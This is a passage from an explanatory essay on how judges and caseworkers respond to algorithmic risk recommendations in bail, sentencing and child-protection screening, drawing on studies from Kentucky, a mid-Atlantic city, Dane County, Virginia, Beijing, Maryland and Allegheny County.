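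The recommendation covered everyone below 14 points, about 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been setting bail without money, which Albright calls lenient bail, in only 32 per cent of cases. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched their existing practice. Legislators wanted fewer people in jail, and they chose a cut-off that judges could follow only by being much more lenient than before.

### What the law required of a judge who disagreed

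The key section, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), uses mandatory language but lets the judge decide whether a defendant is a low or moderate risk. If the risk is low, the court "shall" release the defendant on his own promise to return or on a bond that he pays only if he breaks its terms. Moderate-risk defendants get the same treatment, though the court must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests. The 2011 wording doesn't mention the tool, although Albright reports that the reform made risk levels a compulsory part of the phone call. A later version, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Section 431.066*, directs courts to consider the risk assessment.

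The 2011 section requires written reasons in only one situation. Defendants who can't pay bail earn a credit of $100 for each day in jail, so five days cover a $500 bail. A judge who denies release on this credit because the defendant might flee or endanger others must explain why in a written order. The section does not require written reasons from a judge who demands money from a low-risk defendant.

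A separate section of the same law (Kentucky General Assembly, 2011) is stricter for drug charges that can lead to presumptive probation, requiring judges to give written reasons for refusing to release a defendant without money bail. For other charges, according to Albright, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Neither section provides for notifying a superior. The legislature therefore backed the recommendation but, in most cases, attached almost no penalty to ignoring it.

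### Comparing people on either side of the line

Albright used more than 130,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those cases out to keep the mix of defendants similar.

The broadest comparison is between low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the recommendation, and high-risk defendants, who did not. After the law, lenient bail increased by about 16 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a starting point of 31 per cent. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the true effect probably lies between 12 and 20 points. The 16-point increase is the source of the 50 per cent increase reported in Albright's slides.

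High-risk defendants differ from most of the others, though, so Albright also compared people with risk scores just below 14 with people just above. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail. The recommendation accounts for only part of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for people below the line, and people just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2. That is an increase of about 40 per cent on the 16 per cent of people with a score of 14 who received lenient bail.

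The subtraction works only if judges used the risk levels as much before the law as after it. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The low label increased lenient decisions by 9.9 points after the law and 7.9 before, which suggests that judges used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent, among people near the line.

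That range is not a margin of error. The data from before the law cover less than three months, which makes the old gap noisy, and the lower end depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure. If *s* is the share of cases in which judges already used the levels, then

lowest effect = 6.2 − (1 − *s*) × 6.5 ÷ *s*

With *s* at 0.8 this gives 4.6 points. With *s* at 0.6 it gives 1.9, and at 0.5 it gives slightly less than zero.

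Another check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this share. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had scored no points. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so judges learned nothing from the label. Yet the rate of lenient bail for this group rose from 66 per cent by about 15 percentage points (standard error 2.6).

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a recommendation only conveys a prediction. They are weaker evidence that blame explains the rise in lenient bail. Albright did not measure blame, and judges may simply have obeyed a statute that used the word "shall". Albright also cites a theoretical model by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess in which a recommendation changes what the decision-maker prefers. Obedience or a change of preference could produce the same rise.

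### The arithmetic of blame

An example with invented numbers shows how, in Albright's model, a recommendation can lead a judge to accept more risk. Suppose she weighs the blame for a released defendant's misconduct at 10 and the burden of detaining him at 1.5. If his chance of misconduct is 0.2, the expected blame from releasing him is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so she detains him. If a recommendation to release him cuts the blame to 6, the expected blame falls to 1.2 and she releases him.

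The judge would release anyone whose chance of misconduct was below 15 per cent (1.5 ÷ 10) before the recommendation, and anyone below 25 per cent (1.5 ÷ 6) after it. She would still detain someone with a 30 per cent chance. A recommendation can therefore cover 90 per cent of defendants but change the outcome for only a minority of them.

### Black defendants with the same scores

An earlier version of Albright's paper reports that the recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Before the law took effect, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates, 31 and 30 per cent respectively. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points has a standard error of 3.5, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15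 points.

Black defendants had somewhat higher risk scores on average. If judges had followed every recommendation and demanded money from everyone at high risk, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points. Albright found that, among defendants with identical scores, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often if the defendant was Black.

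Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone, so it doesn't mean that a typical judge treated two similar defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own response to the law, the difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less.

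Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places, where lenient reforms attract more scrutiny. Judges' experience, elections and local crime rates did not explain the difference in judges' responses, but the difference lost statistical significance when Albright accounted for whether a county was rural. Judges in cities might have responded less for other reasons, such as busier courts or more press coverage. Albright's April 2025 version no longer includes the racial analysis, so the political explanation is best treated as a plausible guess. Whatever the reason, a statewide rule that treated defendants with the same score equally widened the racial gap because some judges used it less than others.

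### Why the change faded

In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson examined the same law over a longer period. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became compulsory. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet.

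Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It rose by only 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and fell below its old level within a couple of years.

These findings and Albright's mostly measure different things. A person who receives money bail may pay it and go home, so a judge can drop money bail without changing who is in jail. Before the law, about 31 in 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail but 63 left jail, so roughly 32 of the other 69 must have got out some other way, mostly by paying. If judges had then dropped money bail for 16 of those 69 at random, about 9 more people would have left jail. The actual increase was 4, which suggests that judges mostly dropped it for people who would have paid anyway. This is only a rough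 check, because the two studies don't cover exactly the same cases.

Albright's data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky replaced its tool with the PSA, while Stevenson followed the courts for longer. Albright also compares defendants who received the recommendation with those who did not, so the estimate leaves out any shift that affected both groups. If judges became harsher with everyone, the overall release rate would fall even if the recommendation still had an effect.

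So the two studies are compatible, but a simple version of the incentives view doesn't easily explain why the effect faded. The law still recommended lenient bail, and a judge could still point to it when a released defendant offended. Perhaps that excuse protected judges less as public attention moved on and officials' support weakened. Or judges may have followed the law at first because it was new, then learned that nothing happened when they ignored it. The change of tool in 2013 makes it harder to choose between these explanations.

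Judges also differed widely in how often they followed the recommendation. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the median judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, as recommended. Some judges released more than 70 per cent this way and others almost nobody. Stevenson and Doleac emphasise that Kentucky's judges have to win elections, which makes blame for a lenient mistake especially damaging. They contrast this with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. The governor appoints New Jersey's judges, and two successive governors supported the reform. That fits the incentives view, but New Jersey changed much more than its risk tool, so the comparison can't show how much the appointments mattered.

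A 2015 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly proposed making departures harder for the drug charges that already required written reasons. To refuse release, a judge would need clear and convincing evidence and reasons specific to the defendant. In 2017, according to the law firm Adams Attorneys, the state's Supreme Court tried to speed up release by authorising a standard schedule for low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. The schedule lets them go without paying money, and because it is standard, it leaves an individual judge with less to be blamed for.

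### What this implies for flags

Judges in Kentucky could depart from the recommendation with almost no burden, so Albright's estimates mainly show what happens when a recommendation makes it safer to agree. A flag that goes to a superior also makes it more burdensome to disagree. Suppose the judge in the invented example must now justify detention to the court president, and she counts this as a burden of 1. The burden of detention for her then rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

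| | Cost of releasing the defendant with a 20% risk | Cost of detaining him | Highest risk she will release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 2.0 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Recommendation, free to depart | 1.2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Recommendation, departure costs 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 42% |

In the last row, the judge releases a defendant even if she thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of misconduct. She may be right about him, but the extra burden on her is the same whether her reason for departing is good or bad. A court that wants her to think again would do better to make well-founded departures easy than to place the same burden on every departure.

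The size of the extra burden is guesswork, and the Kentucky evidence is of little use in measuring it. The law did create a possible test, since judges had to write out their reasons in some drug cases but could give a few spoken words in most others. Researchers could compare how often judges departed in the two groups before and after June 2011, if they accounted for other changes to drug law in the same bill. No study appears to have done this. If written reasons made little difference, a court could require them without much fear of pushing judges to conform. A large difference would support Luo's concern about judges who must justify deviations to court leaders.

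Kentucky's percentages shouldn't be applied to China. Kentucky's legislature publicly favoured leniency, so a judge who followed that position could share the blame with elected politicians. A Chinese judge can't formally blame the software, so agreeing with it protects her less, but disagreeing may have worse consequences for her than it did for a judge in Kentucky. The net effect could be larger or smaller than in Kentucky.

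Bail decisions also differ from sentencing decisions. When a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see an obvious mistake to blame on the judge, which is rarely true when a prison sentence is four months too short. A Kentucky judge either demands money or doesn't, so there is no equivalent of the small change a Chinese judge can make to a sentence to clear an alert.

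## Who is right when judge and algorithm differ

If a court makes it more burdensome to deviate, judges will deviate less, which is an improvement only if most of the deviations were mistakes. Researchers have found ways to estimate how often US judges are right to override a tool in bail decisions, but their answers partly conflict. Prison sentences are harder to evaluate because it is unclear what would show that a sentence was right.

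### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a tool recommends releasing a man before trial but the judge detains him, nobody can find out whether the tool was right that he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. If the judge releases someone the tool would have detained, researchers can check what he did next. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases have an outcome to study.

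One way to estimate what detained people would have done if released is to assume they would have behaved like released people with the same risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this ignores anything a judge notices that isn't in the data. If a judge detained a man because the police report describes threats to a witness, he is probably riskier than released men with his score. A researcher who makes this assumption presumes that judges know nothing useful beyond the score, when the aim was to find out whether they do.

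It is hard to tell whether judges or an algorithm do better without assuming something about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges with a risk tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. When it allowed for anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants misbehaving if released, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

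Judges also have aims other than prediction, so a ruling that looks like a bad forecast may not be a forecast. A sentencing judge may consider what the offender deserves and whether the punishment will deter others. Even at bail hearings, judges may not think in probabilities. The behavioural-science organisation ideas42 (2021) found that New York judges weigh reasons for and against release instead of estimating the chance that a defendant will return to court. When researchers asked one judge how likely a defendant's return must be to justify release, the judge replied, "I have never thought about it that way." Crowded dockets and the fear of public criticism, which Esthappan described, also lead judges to base rulings on more than prediction.

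Part of this difficulty doesn't arise in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. Judges may still have other aims, but they aren't supposed to act on them.

### Strict and lenient judges

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges who released different shares of similar defendants. About 60 judges staff the city's bail court around the clock on a rota, so a defendant's judge depends mostly on when the police arrest him. Among defendants who arrive in the same period and kind of shift, the choice of judge is close to random. The researchers checked that judges' caseloads matched on every characteristic in their data.

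In an invented example, three judges each receive 100 defendants with low risk scores, and the three groups are alike. Judge A releases 80, of whom 8 (10 per cent) misbehave. Judge B releases 90, of whom 10 (about 11 per cent) misbehave. Judge C releases all 100, and 12 misbehave. If Judge A had released everyone, about 12 of her defendants would also have misbehaved. Eight of those she released did, so about 4 of the 20 she detained would have misbehaved too. Their risk was about 20 per cent, twice that of the people she released, so she was choosing fairly well.

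Courts rarely have a judge like Judge C for every kind of defendant. When they don't, researchers draw a line through the other judges' rates and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. In this example, that also gives about 12 per cent.

### Sixty-two judges against one tool

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, along with the defendant's record, charges and address. The tool recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new crime, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges released 54 per cent of these people and detained 12 per cent of those the tool recommended releasing. Overall, judges overrode the tool in 18 per cent of cases.

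To compare a judge with the tool, the researchers started with the share of defendants she released, say 80 per cent, and found the risk score below which the tool would also release 80 per cent. They then estimated, from the differences between strict and lenient judges, how many of the tool's 80 per cent would misbehave. The last step is a subtraction:

gap = *M*<sub>judge</sub> − *M*<sub>tool</sub>

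*M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. If a judge releases 400 of 500 defendants and 72 of them do either, her *M* is 18 per cent. If the tool would also have released 400, and 60 of those would have done either, its *M* is 15 per cent and her gap is 3 percentage points.

Comparing the judge and the tool at the same release rate removes the effect of leniency. A judge who thinks the city detains too many people will override the tool often, but if she releases defendants in the order of their scores, her gap will be zero. The gap measures only whether she judges risk better or worse than the tool.

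About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool (standard error 6 points). On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The other 10 per cent, roughly six judges, beat the tool. The version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 gives the same shares of 90 and 10 per cent.

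The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results. The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would misbehave if the city released everyone. Among the 83 per cent whom judges did release, the rate was 15.9 per cent. If both figures are right, only about 9 per cent of the people kept in jail would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those who went free. That is possible, since some of them were in jail only because they couldn't pay bail. But the 14.7 per cent is an extrapolation with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7 per cent, the people in jail would have had a risk of about 21 per cent, and the judges' choices would look much more sensible.

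The comparison with the tool depends less on extrapolation, because some judges released everyone with a low score. At least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the tool even when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed that all the remaining defendants would misbehave, the assumption least favourable to the tool. To check whether these judges cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. A more sophisticated machine-learning model that they built for comparison did better than 95 per cent of judges.

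A judge's gap was also fairly stable over time, which luck would not explain. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and the correlation between the gaps in the two halves was 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, so the court president couldn't have identified the better judges from their override rates. Flagging every deviation would have put the same pressure on them as on the worse judges. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training didn't distinguish the two groups either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but with so many characteristics tested, that could easily be due to chance.

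### What the better judges used

Both groups used the information in the risk score in much the same way. They released similar shares of defendants at each score, and both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than others with the same score. They differed in how they used information that the tool ignored.

Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges' decisions and another to imitate the worse judges', using only the tool's inputs. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, so something outside those inputs was helping them. The worse judges would have improved by mechanically following their own habits, since they did worse than the model that imitated them.

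The worse judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, even though both facts did predict misconduct. So the worse judges often had the relevant information but focused on the wrong parts of it, rather than simply being harsh or lenient.

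Worse judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After they heard a case in which a defendant, free before trial, had been arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate didn't change. The earlier case contained almost no information about the new defendants, and usually another judge had released the defendant in it. The worse judges' release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

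Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less to race. They were also more likely to order drug treatment or supervision instead of money bail. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see a low misconduct rate among her defendants even if she is no better at spotting who is risky. Part of what looks like better prediction may therefore be better use of the available conditions, and a tool that only recommends release or detention can't set conditions.

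The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to classify each one reliably, so the researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated chance that she was worse than the tool was below 90 per cent. Some judges in that group are probably worse than the tool. As a whole, though, the group reduced misconduct by 1.5 points, while the other group increased it by 3.5 points.

### An earlier simulation in New York

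Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise an earlier study, published in 2018, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also compared judges at different release rates, using a simulation based on past bail decisions in New York City. Kleinberg's team trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct, mainly missed court dates. They used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to estimate what detained people would have done if released. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, they tried several assumptions about their behaviour.

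In the simulation, releasing defendants in order of the model's predicted risk, lowest first, could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more misconduct. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges picked the additional people they detained from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

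The current charge misled judges most. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to detain low-risk people who faced a serious one. This resembles the double counting that Goh and colleagues later found in the same city. Kleinberg's team also found that a model trained to copy the judges outperformed them. In the mid-Atlantic city, such a model outperformed only the worse group of judges.

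Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic prediction mistakes. Because that figure is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the 90 per cent from the other city. Rambachan also found that replacing judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes would improve outcomes, but the effect of replacing all their decisions depended on how much one valued release compared with preventing misconduct. No city has run the system that Kleinberg's team simulated, and the simulated gains depend on judges following the model every time.

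### Needless cash bail in Dane County

By contrast, evidence from the randomized trial in Dane County favours the court. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial to estimate how the PSA would have performed if the court had always followed its recommendations. For both missed court dates and new violent offences, the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the court did, with or without the PSA's advice. Most of the extra errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it.

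The trial had no group of cases that the tool decided alone, so the researchers worked from the cases where the tool and the court disagreed. Among the 943 defendants whose cases the court decided without the printout, the court gave a signature bond to 195 for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 for whom the tool recommended a signature bond. The trial recorded how the 195 behaved on a signature bond, but nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved on one.

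Suppose, with an invented figure, that 40 of the 195 missed court. The court was wrong about those 40, and the tool was wrong about the other 155, so the tool made 115 more errors. Even if it was right about all 89 of the other cases, it still made at least 26 more errors overall. In general, if *m* of the 195 misbehaved,

smallest possible excess of errors by the tool = (195 − 2*m*) − 89

This is above zero as long as *m* is below 53, or about 27 per cent of the 195. Ben-Michael and colleagues used similar reasoning but calculated tighter limits by including the cases with the printout. This reasoning also explains why the tool's disadvantage was clearer for some outcomes than for others. About 30 per cent of the people who received signature bonds committed a new offence of some kind, which is too many for this simple calculation to show whether the tool was worse. Violent offences are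 much rarer, so a tool that demands cash more often than the court will almost inevitably look worse on that outcome.

The calculation also treats every error as equally bad. In the invented example, the tool was the better guide to the 195 cases if a missed court date is more than about four times as bad as a needless demand for cash (155 ÷ 40 is just under 4). The researchers' method allows any such weight, but somebody has to choose it. The study also counts a demand for cash as correct if the defendant would miss court without it, even if he would also miss court after paying.

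Several differences between the studies help to reconcile the findings from Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues gave the tool the same release rate as each judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA as officials had set it, with cash bail recommended in 36 per cent of cases, while the court demanded it in 25 per cent. Many of the PSA's errors may have come from a cut-off that was too strict, but Griffin and colleagues found that the tool also didn't rank defendants especially well. The mid-Atlantic city had its own tool, which its designers had tested on local defendants.

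The results may also depend on the judge. A Harvard article reposted by The Good Men Project says a single judge handled the Dane County hearings over 30 months. If so, that judge could belong to the skilled minority, and we can't tell how others in the county would have done.

A large language model tested in the same study did worse than the court. The analysis dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current models could do, but a better model wouldn't fix a badly chosen cut-off.

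### Reoffending in Virginia

Sentencing studies face both missing outcomes and mixed aims. Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar, examined more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny in which judges used Virginia's sentencing tool. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, when the tool recommended an alternative to prison, about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71 per cent if the judge chose incarceration. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

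But judges decided who went into each group, and they presumably didn't choose at random. Suppose everyone recommended for an alternative to prison has the same score but belongs to one of two types. The first type has an 8 per cent chance of reoffending and the second a 32 per cent chance, whatever the sentence. If the second type makes up 25 per cent of the people judges divert and 74 per cent of those they imprison, the reoffending rates will be 14 and about 26 per cent. That is almost exactly Ho's gap, although in this example the sentence has no effect on reoffending.

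If that is what happened, the same figures support the opposite conclusion about judges. Among people with identical scores, they would have recognised many of those more likely to reoffend, and their overrides would have reflected knowledge the tool lacked. If prison itself made people reoffend, perhaps because they lost their jobs, the overrides did harm. Ho's two percentages fit either explanation or a mixture of both.

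A simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, gives a reason to doubt Ho's stronger conclusion. It uses the simple fix for missing outcomes, assuming that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score who went free. On that assumption, following every recommendation in Virginia would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending. If judges were imprisoning the riskier people within each score, the increase would be larger. Virginia's legislature might still accept it, since the tool was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison.

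Race makes the gap even harder to interpret. Ho found that when the tool recommended an alternative, Black offenders were 6 per cent less likely than similar white offenders to receive one, and served about a month longer. If the police also arrest Black people more readily, the offenders whom judges imprisoned would have more recorded reoffending without committing more crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn about studies that measure crime by arrests, because arrests depend partly on how many police officers an area has.

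Ho suggests encouraging judges to pause and reconsider when they deviate from the algorithm's advice, which amounts to a deviation flag that only the judge sees. Judges' overrides may reflect both useful knowledge and racial bias, and a pause would be most useful if it helped judges tell them apart.

### Judges who follow recommendations more often

Anwar and colleagues at RAND avoid the sorting that undermines Ho's comparison. They measure reoffending across each judge's whole caseload, including defendants the judge detained. Judges who often followed recommendations for release let out more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, but the reoffending rates in their caseloads were no different. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more.

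In a hypothetical example, two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. One releases 60 and the other 20, and 15 of each judge's defendants are later arrested for something new. The second judge has jailed 40 more people without reducing new arrests. This is good evidence against overrides of that kind, provided the defendants were in fact similar.

This finding is weaker evidence that the tool identifies the right people to release. Because the study concerns recommendations for release, a judge who follows them often is also a lenient judge. She might have released three times as many people by ignoring the tool and trusting nearly everyone, with reoffending just as low. Similarly, Angelova and colleagues found that judges with higher release rates in the city they studied had no more misconduct among the people they released. Both results suggest that many American judges could detain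 fewer people at little risk to the public. Courts could do this without any tool, though a recommendation might make it easier for judges.

### Beijing's harsh and lenient judges

A Chinese deviation alert usually concerns the length of a sentence, and no later event can show whether the judge or the algorithm was right about that. The alert only compares the judge's sentence with those of other judges.

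What researchers can measure is how much judges differ. The Beijing data of Wu Yuhao contain 47,655 sentences that 340 district-court judges gave between 2014 and 2020. Wu used a multilevel model, which splits the variation in sentences into differences between judges and differences among cases that the same judge decided. The judge's share is

share = variance between judges ÷ (variance between judges + variance within judges' caseloads)

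For theft, the two variances are 18.08 and 214.2, so the share is 18.08 ÷ 232.28, or 7.8 per cent. Such shares don't show how many months are at stake, but the square root of the variance between judges gives the typical difference in months between one judge and the average. The last two columns of the table show how many judges Wu's method would pick out at two thresholds.

| Crime | Share of variation due to the judge | Typical difference between judges | Judges more than 1 standard deviation from the average | Judges more than 2 standard deviations away |
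|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 7.8% | 4 months | 24% | 7% |
| Fraud | 6.1% | 11 months | 26% | 6% |
| Intentional injury | 11.3% | 5 months | 28% | 9% |
| Robbery | 7.0% | 10 months | 22% | 8% |
| Traffic offences | 5.3% | 3 months | 23% | 7% |

Fraud has one of the smallest shares and the largest difference in months, because fraud sentences vary so much for other reasons. A four-month difference in a theft sentence is serious for the person serving it. Some of the difference may come from the cases, though. The Supreme People's Court's 2015 opinion tells courts to assign cases mainly at random, but each district's judges hear that district's thefts, which may be worse than those elsewhere.

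Wu's explanation for the high share in injury cases makes it harder to say who is right. Theft and fraud sentences depend heavily on the amount of money, which leaves a judge little room. In injury cases the judge has to weigh family quarrels, provocation and the victim's own behaviour, and Wu thinks judges with different lives and values weigh them differently. In these cases a judge is also most likely to have information that the software lacks. If the model records the victim's fault only as present or absent, it can't distinguish a rude remark from years of abuse, and a judge who takes account of the abuse will look lenient.

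Some of the outliers may also be due to chance. Judges in the robbery sample decided about 11 robberies each, and a judge's robbery sentences typically differ from that judge's average by 37 months. An average of 11 such sentences can easily be off by 11 months by chance, which is as large as the typical difference between judges. Wu's model reduces this problem by adjusting for the facts of each crime, but does not remove it. Chance affects the theft results much less because each judge decided about 85 cases. Angelova and colleagues corrected their results for chance variation, and a court that wants to single out harsh judges should do the same.

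Wu worries most about judges who deviate in several kinds of crime. Of the 340 judges, 73 (21 per cent) were more than one standard deviation from the average in at least two crimes. But the judges handled about 3.4 of the five crimes on average, and a quarter of them count as outliers in each, so about 20 per cent would be outliers in two or more even if deviations in different crimes were unrelated. The figures are more suggestive for judges who were harsh in at least three crimes, as Wu found seven and chance would produce two to four. Most of the deviation therefore seems to concern particular offences, perhaps because a judge takes a different view of them, and very little of it looks like general severity.

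A threshold set in standard deviations flags about the same share of judges however closely they agree. If the typical difference in theft sentences fell from four months to two, roughly 7 per cent of judges would still be outliers, even though their deviations would be half as large. A court could avoid this by setting the threshold in months.

Even a judge whose sentence is a real outlier may not be responsible for it. Wu notes that other panel members, the adjudication committee or a court leader can influence the sentence. After an alert, a judge could therefore be asked to explain a sentence that her superior wanted.

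The method that worked for bail could only partly settle who is right about sentences. With random assignment of cases, researchers could measure quite precisely how many months a harsh judge adds, and by following offenders after their release they could learn whether the extra months prevented any crime. But if thieves who served 20 months reoffended as often as thieves who served 12, a judge who gives 20 months because she thinks the theft deserves it would have no reason to change her mind.

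## Whether judges notice a wrong recommendation

In the American trials, advice changed about six rulings in 100. That small effect doesn't show whether judges would notice a wrong recommendation, because the tool may have been right in most of the cases where they followed it.

The evidence from working institutions comes from accidental errors in the advice, because no court would knowingly give judges bad advice in real cases. The rest comes from laboratory experiments, mostly with lay people.

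### Arithmetic errors in Maryland

In Maryland's circuit courts, court staff fill in a worksheet that turns the facts of a case into a recommended sentence, which the judge is free to ignore. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) looked for worksheets whose recommendation didn't fit the facts. These errors appear to be accidental and unrelated to what the judge wanted. Defendants with the same facts could therefore receive different recommendations by chance, and a consistent difference in their sentences would be caused by the recommendation.

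About 10 per cent of the recommendations contained an error, according to the 2011 working paper that preceded the article. In drug cases, the direct effect of a recommendation was roughly half the size of the overall correlation between recommendations and sentences. Suppose that when recommendations differ by 10 months because the crimes differ, sentences differ by 8 months. A 10-month error in a case with the same facts would then change the sentence by about 4 months. The other 4 months of the difference arise because judges punish worse crimes more, even without a worksheet.

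In violent crime cases, judges discounted recommendations that were too high, much as they did in drug cases, but went along more readily with recommendations that were too low. For property crimes, the working paper found no sign that the worksheet affected the sentence.

A judge who followed the worksheets automatically would pass on the full error whether the recommendation was too high or too low. Maryland's judges clearly didn't do that, but it's less clear whether they noticed the errors. A judge who gives a robber less than a mistaken recommendation may have spotted the mistake or may have thought the figure harsh. When the figure was too low, a judge who already leaned towards leniency may have welcomed it as justification for a lighter sentence, as Albright's model would predict. The records don't include judges' reasons for their sentences.

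Experience seems to have reduced errors a good deal. Staff made fewer on common offences, and those who completed more worksheets made fewer overall. Judges also relied less on the worksheet for common offences, so they relied on it most in unfamiliar cases, where its recommendation was most likely to be wrong. Software trained on past judgments could have the same weakness, since it has fewer examples of rare crimes to learn from.

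The errors had little effect on how long people spent in prison. Bushway and colleagues attribute this to parole boards, which counteracted what remained of the guidelines' influence. Where parole existed, it therefore partly protected defendants with mistaken sentences.

### A fault in a child-protection tool

The hotline in Allegheny County provides a more detailed test, although it involved call workers, not judges. After the county introduced its risk score in August 2016, staff discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs. The main fault was that database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones the workers saw.

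The workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise. Calls that should have carried the tool's strongest warning were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed, even when one component was more than 12 points too low. The investigations also supported the workers' suspicions, with social workers then opening a case for more than half of the underestimated calls in the 11 to 15 band, compared with 15 per cent of the other calls.

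Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, and they clearly held back only in the highest band. When the screen marked a call for investigation, a supervisor had to approve any refusal. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the marked calls, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that workers were correcting the tool, and to some extent they were. But before the tool arrived, workers had investigated 58 per cent of the calls that deserved the mark. Calls marked by mistake should on average have been less worrying than those, yet workers investigated them about as often. The false marks therefore probably led workers to investigate some families they would otherwise have left alone. Since the hotline investigated about 45 per cent of calls before and after the tool arrived, each of these investigations may have replaced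 another.

A worker could also get the right answer without noticing a fault. She could base her decision on an alarming story she heard on the phone, or on the family's record in the county's data system, and pay little attention to the number.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' access to this independent information and their experience of deciding without a score were key reasons for the result. They wonder whether workers who had never done the job without the tool would do as well. They are also unsure whether the software should have displayed its inputs, because workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

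Many judges have less information to check a recommendation against than these workers did. A Kentucky judge who hears the word "moderate" over the phone can't tell that the officer has miscounted a point. A Chinese judge has the whole case file, but if she is short of time she may read the software's extract instead.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

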